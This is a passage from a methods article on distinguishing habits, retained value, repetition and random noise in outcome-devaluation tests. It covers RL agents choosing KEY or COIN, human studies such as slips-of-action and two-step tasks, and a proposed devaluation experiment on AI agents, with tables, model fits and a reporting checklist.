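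*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) applies the same logic to people. Participants responded more to stimuli whose outcome had lost its value than to stimuli whose outcome had never been valuable. Random responding would have affected both equally. Participants also knew very well which outcome each stimulus signalled, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference.

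The comparison fails with an epsilon-greedy agent, which takes KEY no more often than an idle action once COIN is worth more. Removing the coin helps, because an agent that assigns KEY any positive value then takes it 93% of the time, while a fully adjusted agent values all three available actions equally. If small errors in the learned values break this tie, KEY should have the highest value in about a third of separately trained networks.

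The simple comparison also fails when the reference policy already favours KEY, as with the agent that kept its sevenfold preference after full adjustment. Dividing the observed ratio by the reference policy's ratio corrects for this. The result is 1 for a fully adjusted agent and 4.5 for an agent with a retained value of 0.3 and a penalty weight of 0.2.

Generalisation between similar actions is harder to correct for. KEY and COIN both involve picking something up, and a network may have learned that picking things up earns reward. If this alone gives KEY a value of 0.2, an agent with a β of 5 will take KEY 2.7 times as often as it walks into a wall, even though it has adjusted fully to the loss of the chest. Picking up a pebble that never earned any reward would be a better comparison than walking into a wall.

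The experimenter can also make the opposite error and miss retained value. If the comparison action is picking up a broken key, training on working keys may have raised its value to 0.3 as well, and the agent would then take both actions equally often. Including several unrewarded actions, some more like KEY than others, would show how much the rate of each action depends on its similarity to KEY.

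### Making the agent less random

The experimenter can also lower epsilon or the temperature at test without changing the trained values. KEY choices that come from noise should then disappear as long as a better action is available, but so do those that come from a small retained value. The table gives the KEY rate for three retained values and, in brackets, the ratio of KEY choices to choices of a single idle action.

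| β at test | KEY worth 0 | KEY worth 0.1 | KEY worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% (1) | 23.2% (1.1) | 27.0% (1.3) |
| 5 | 6.6% (1) | 10.4% (1.6) | 24.0% (4.5) |
| 10 | 0.7% (1) | 1.8% (2.7) | 11.8% (20) |
| 20 | under 0.1% (1) | under 0.1% (7.4) | 1.8% (403) |

An experimenter who tested only at a β of 20 would see almost no KEY choices in any column. Testing across a range of β values is more informative, because the log-odds of choosing KEY over an idle action rise linearly with β, with a slope equal to the retained value. For a fully adjusted agent, the line is flat.

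A higher β increases the ratio but leaves fewer choices to estimate it from. Detecting a retained value of 0.1 with 80% power takes roughly 5,300 decisions at a β of 1, 560 at a β of 5 and 20,000 at a β of 20. For small retained values at this junction, the most efficient β is about 5.

As epsilon falls to 0, an epsilon-greedy agent's KEY rate changes linearly and ends at either 0 or 1. A curve suggests that getting the key takes more than one exploratory step. If it takes two, halving epsilon cuts the rate to about a quarter. Sweeping epsilon shows only whether KEY is the greedy choice.

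Lowering the temperature also does not separate retained value from a preference built into a policy network, because it strengthens both. Halving the temperature squares every ratio between action probabilities. A sevenfold preference inherited from a reference policy becomes 49-fold, as it would if the preference came from retained value.

### Fitting value, lapses and repetition together

A model can estimate several causes at once. One suitable form is

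P(a) = (1 − λ) × exp(βQ(a) + κH(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b) + κH(b)) + λ/4

Here λ is the lapse rate, the probability that the agent picks uniformly at random among the four actions. H(a) is a running record of how often the agent has recently chosen action a, and κ sets how strongly the agent tends to repeat recent choices. After each choice, H moves a small step towards 1 for the chosen action and towards 0 for the others, regardless of reward.

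Leaving lapses out of the model can badly distort the estimate of retained value. Suppose an agent has a β of 20, a lapse rate of 10% and a retained value of 0.3 for KEY. It takes KEY 4.1% of the time, COIN 90.9% and each idle action 2.5%. A model without lapses fits these rates perfectly with a β of 7.2 and a retained value of only 0.07. The fitted β is too low because nearly all the idle choices are lapses, and a model without lapses can only produce that many with a low β.

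Once the model includes a lapse term, different parameter values can predict the same choices. For an agent that has fully adjusted to devaluation, a β of 20 with 10% lapses and a β of 7.2 with no lapses both give 92.5% for COIN and 2.5% for each other action. Before devaluation, however, the first agent takes each idle action 2.5% of the time and the second takes it 0.07% of the time. The experimenter should therefore fit both phases together, provided the action rule stayed the same.

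Parameter recovery can reveal such problems before they affect the conclusions. The experimenter simulates agents with known values of v, β, λ and κ, gives each one as many decisions as the real agent will have, fits the model, and compares the estimates with the true values. The simplest case has no lapses or repetition. With β at 5 and 200 decisions after devaluation, estimates of a true retained value of 0.3 should then have a standard deviation of about 0.035. If adding λ and κ makes the estimates vary much more, the test has too few decisions or the wrong mix of actions. The simulations should also include agents with no retained value, to measure the false positive rate.

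Good recovery shows only that the method works when the model is right. If a real agent has an inherited preference for KEY and the model has no term for it, the estimate of v or κ will include the effect of that preference. Simulating agents with such a preference and fitting the incomplete model to them would show how large the error could be.

Models of human choice often include repetition but not lapses. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) and *Devaluation and sequential decisions* both used a softmax rule that adds a bonus ρ to the value of the previous choice. Both applied it to a two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. Because β multiplies the bonus, Sjoerds and colleagues' average estimates imply that the bonus added about 1 to the log-odds of repeating a choice.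 Neither model had a separate lapse rate, so lapses would have lowered the estimated β.

### Habits without values

Repetition deserves its own term, since an agent may keep taking an action simply because it has taken it often. Kevin Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in *Habits without Values* (2019) that habits form this way. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues explain in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) that simulations of such a process reproduced the main findings from habit experiments. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) traces the idea to Thorndike's much older law of exercise, which held that people tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward.

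A repetition habit can look almost exactly like retained value. An agent with a β of 5 and a κ of 1.5, trained until H matches its own choice rates, takes KEY 98% of the time. After devaluation it assigns KEY no value, but its record of past choices still biases it toward KEY. On its first test decision it takes KEY 23% of the time and each idle action 5.3%. The partly adjusted agent's rates are 24% and 5.4%.

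If H keeps changing during the test, the difference appears later. As the agent chooses COIN more often, its record shifts and the KEY rate falls to about 2%, the same as for each idle action, without any feedback about the chest. An agent with a fixed retained value of 0.3 would keep taking KEY 24% of the time. But if repetition during training left a permanent preference in a frozen network, the KEY rate would not fall, and test choices alone could not separate habit from value.

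The remedy is to separate a stimulus's value from how often it is chosen in training. Nebe and colleagues did this with eight stimuli that were each worth a fixed number of points. For example, two were worth 5 points. In each session, one appeared 30 times beside a 3-point stimulus and 10 times beside a 7-point stimulus, and the other had these numbers reversed. A participant who always took the better option would choose the first 30 times and the second 10 times. Participants saw how many points both options earned, so they could learn the values equally well.

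After five days of training, participants saw the two 5-point stimuli together for the first time, without feedback. A preference for the one they had chosen more often could not come from a difference in reward. Across their tasks, Nebe and colleagues found that choosing something more often in training increased habit strength at test. This kind of habit was only weakly related to habit measures based on value.

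The same design would work in the maze. A brass key and an iron key could each open a chest worth 1. The brass key would usually be offered beside a coin worth 0.5, and the iron key would usually be offered beside a gem worth 1.5. If the agent takes the brass key more often than the iron one after devaluation, frequency has contributed to its preference. If it takes both equally often and more often than a pebble, retained value is the more likely explanation.

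### How human studies separate errors from habits

Experimenters who test people can't read probabilities from a program, so they rely on difference scores and control tasks. In Sjoerds and colleagues' version of the slips-of-action test, 28 participants learned which key to press for each of six animal pictures to win another animal worth points. The experimenters then made two of the six outcomes worthless in each block. Participants had one second to press the key for a valuable outcome or hold back for a worthless one. The index of devaluation sensitivity is the percentage of responses for valuable outcomes minus the percentage for devalued ones.

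Participants responded on 82.2% of valuable trials and 15.8% of devalued trials, which gives an average index of about 66. In a control task, the experimenters crossed out the pictures directly, so participants didn't have to remember which outcome each picture signalled. They still responded wrongly on 8.2% of the crossed-out trials, so about half the slips may reflect a general difficulty in withholding responses. Sjoerds and colleagues point out that the control is imperfect because a strong habit of responding to the picture could cause errors in both tasks.

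An index of zero is ambiguous because participants can score zero by pressing on every trial, pressing at random, or never pressing. In the study by Sjoerds and colleagues, three participants scored around zero or below, mainly because they responded too little for valuable outcomes. They also performed unusually in the other phases, in some cases near chance. The researchers attributed this to inattention or misunderstanding and excluded them from the correlations. An experimenter who saw only the index might have classified them as habitual.

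*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) combined devaluation with the two-step task. In the first experiment, 90 people played one game for gold coins and another for silver, and paid one cent for each choice. After 200 trials, the experimenters announced that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn nothing. Participants then made 20 decisions without feedback, ten in each game, and could save money by not responding in the devalued game.

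The score was the number of responses in the valuable game minus the number in the worthless one. Scores clustered around 0 and 10 and averaged 3.4. A person one standard deviation higher in model-based learning scored 1.26 points higher, but model-free learning did not predict the score. To check that the devaluation had worked, Gillan and colleagues gave participants four seconds to collect coins freely. They took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones, so most people who kept responding in the worthless game knew its coins were worthless.

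The second experiment, with 95 people, used one game in which the two first choices usually led to different coins. For 50 trials before devaluation, the coin that was about to lose its value came with a 90% chance of reward and the other with a 10% chance. Participants chose the more rewarding option 72% of the time, so this rate could fall substantially after devaluation. They then had to make ten choices, with no option to decline. Model-based learning, but not model-free learning, again predicted how often they chose the valuable coin.

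Random choice affects this measure more. To illustrate the result, Gillan and colleagues labelled people as habitual if fewer than 60% of their choices were for the valuable coin. Someone choosing at random would be labelled habitual in 62% of ten-choice tests. The main analysis used the continuous score, but a random chooser's score would also fall between the habitual and goal-directed extremes.

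Noise probably doesn't explain why model-based learning predicted devaluation sensitivity. Random choices would weaken the signs of both model-based and model-free learning, so model-free learning should then have predicted sensitivity too. The relationship also remained after the researchers controlled for how well participants understood the task. In the first experiment, sensitivity was not significantly related to a repetition parameter in the fitted model. To deal with inattention, the researchers removed 18 of the 111 people recruited for that experiment for missing more than a tenth of the trials, two for implausible reaction times and one for almost always pressing the same key.

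Forced-response tasks control how long people have to prepare an answer. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised pairing four stimuli with four keys for 4,000 trials and another for about 40. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two stimuli. The heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often, but only when time was short. With four keys, a random error lands on the old key one time in three, so a higher proportion of errors on that key suggests habit. The same benchmark applies to KEY and the two idle actions.

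In a two-key task, errors alone cannot separate random responding from retained responses, because every wrong press after a swap is also the old response. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their two-key task in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), but they can still compare swapped stimuli with unchanged ones. When people had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they answered correctly on 89% of unchanged trials and 64% of swapped trials, whereas general carelessness should have lowered accuracy on both.

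Their devaluation test shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. After 1,440 training trials, 29 people had to withhold their response when a stimulus signalled an outcome that the experimenters had declared worthless. When they had the least time to respond to these stimuli, they did not reliably press the trained key more often than the key that had never been correct. When they had longer, they clearly did. This suggested that habits grew stronger with time to think, but much of the increase came from two people who had acted against the instructions.

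Rafei and colleagues also calculated a habit index, which is 1 minus the difference between the response rates for valuable and devalued outcomes. The index fell when people had more time to respond, while raw responses rose. It has the same weakness as the slips-of-action score, since anyone who ignores the stimuli scores 1. People under time pressure may score higher because they guess more. Rafei and colleagues say they can't fully separate early habitual slips from random errors without a group that had little training.

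### A proposed experiment for AI agents

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment on AI agents to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour: weak goal-directed control and overly strong habits. The experiment has not yet taken place.

The agent would earn rewards for responding to cues. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy would train at length. After devaluation, the experimenter would test both without feedback, ask which outcome each response earned, and then silence the cue-to-response pathway. The two explanations predict different results in an agent that keeps responding:

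| Measure | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to devaluation | Similar after brief and long training | Only after long training |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | Does not restore sensitivity | Restores sensitivity |

A language model may have read about habits, so it could produce the expected behaviour without having formed a habit. To test this, Schulz and Scheuber would give an untrained copy a written account of the training history. If that copy behaved like the trained one, the behavioural results could come from the text alone. Silencing avoids this problem because it changes the network and leaves the input unchanged, but it requires separate goal-directed and habit components, which current networks rarely have. Schulz and Scheuber leave out the repetition account because it makes the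 same predictions as excess habit in this design.

The proposal doesn't specify an action rule for the test, and the rule could change the answer to each question. Long training often makes a policy less random. If the briefly trained copy has a β of 2 and the copy with long training has a β of 5, full adjustment leaves 29% of KEY responding in the first and 7% in the second. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that brief training produced the stronger habit. Greedy evaluation could instead exaggerate a difference, if KEY's retained value were just below the coin's after brief training and just above it after long training.

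Silencing part of a network may also make its choices more random, which could be mistaken for restored sensitivity to devaluation. But an agent that has not adjusted to the devaluation, and whose β fell from 5 to 1, would still take KEY 2.7 times as often as each idle action, whereas real restoration would bring the ratio to 1. Random responding also lowers scores on the knowledge test. An agent that knows every answer but responds at random on 20% of trials would score 90% on a two-option test.

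The design therefore needs the same action rule and noise settings for every copy in every phase, including the knowledge test. It also needs a response whose outcome keeps its value and one that never earned a reward. A temperature sweep before and after silencing would show whether the intervention changed preferences or only weakened them. To cover the repetition account, the experimenter could train the agent on equally valuable responses but let it choose some more often than others.

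The experimenter must also check that the devaluation worked. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. The agent's equivalent of collecting coins freely would be a choice between the chest and a box that had always been empty. An agent that knows the chest is worthless should open both equally often, unless it has a habit of opening chests.

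### Analysing the three example agents

Suppose an experimenter records 1,000 decisions from each agent after devaluation, without knowing that β is 5. The counts below are expected values, and the estimates assume that COIN is worth 0.5 and the idle actions are worth 0.

| | Fully adjusted | Partly adjusted | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEY choices | 66 | 240 | 913 |
| COIN choices | 802 | 653 | 75 |
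| Choices of the two idle actions combined | 132 | 107 | 12 |
| KEY choices per choice of one idle action | 1.0 | 4.5 | 152 |
| Estimated value of KEY | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| KEY rate at half the temperature | 0.7% | 11.8% | 99.3% |
| KEY rate under greedy evaluation | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The fully adjusted agent took KEY 66 times, but it took each idle action just as often. Noise is enough to explain all 66 choices, although the data can't rule out a retained value of a few hundredths. Halving the temperature nearly eliminates the KEY choices.

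In the partly adjusted agent, noise can account for about 54 of the 240 KEY choices, since the agent chose each idle action about 54 times. Halving the temperature raises the ratio of KEY to idle choices from 4.5 to 20, as the softmax rule predicts. The ratio would not rise this way if most of the KEY and idle choices were lapses.

The estimate of 0.30 measures a preference but doesn't show that the agent values keys. The experimenter should check whether the KEY rate falls during the test, which would suggest a repetition habit, and whether a reference model has the same preference. If the rate doesn't fall, the reference model doesn't share the preference, and the agent also chooses KEY more often than a pebble, retained value is the best explanation.

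The unadjusted agent's KEY choices are far too frequent to be noise. Its estimate has the largest standard error because it is based on only 12 idle choices. The most useful next step is the test with the chest and the empty box, since an agent that never registered the devaluation would not be expected to change its choices.

### What a report should state

- The action rule in each phase, with epsilon or temperature, any truncation of unlikely actions, and how the program breaks ties.
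- How often the agent took every action before and after devaluation, including one that never earned a reward and one that kept its value.
- The numbers of decisions, episodes and separately trained networks.
- How the experimenter devalued the outcome, and what showed that the agent had registered it.
- The results for an identical copy without the devaluation, the random floor and, if training used one, the reference policy's choice rates.
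- How often the agent chose the devalued action in training, and whether that rate changed during the test.
- Any fitted model, with the range of parameters that it recovered from simulated agents.
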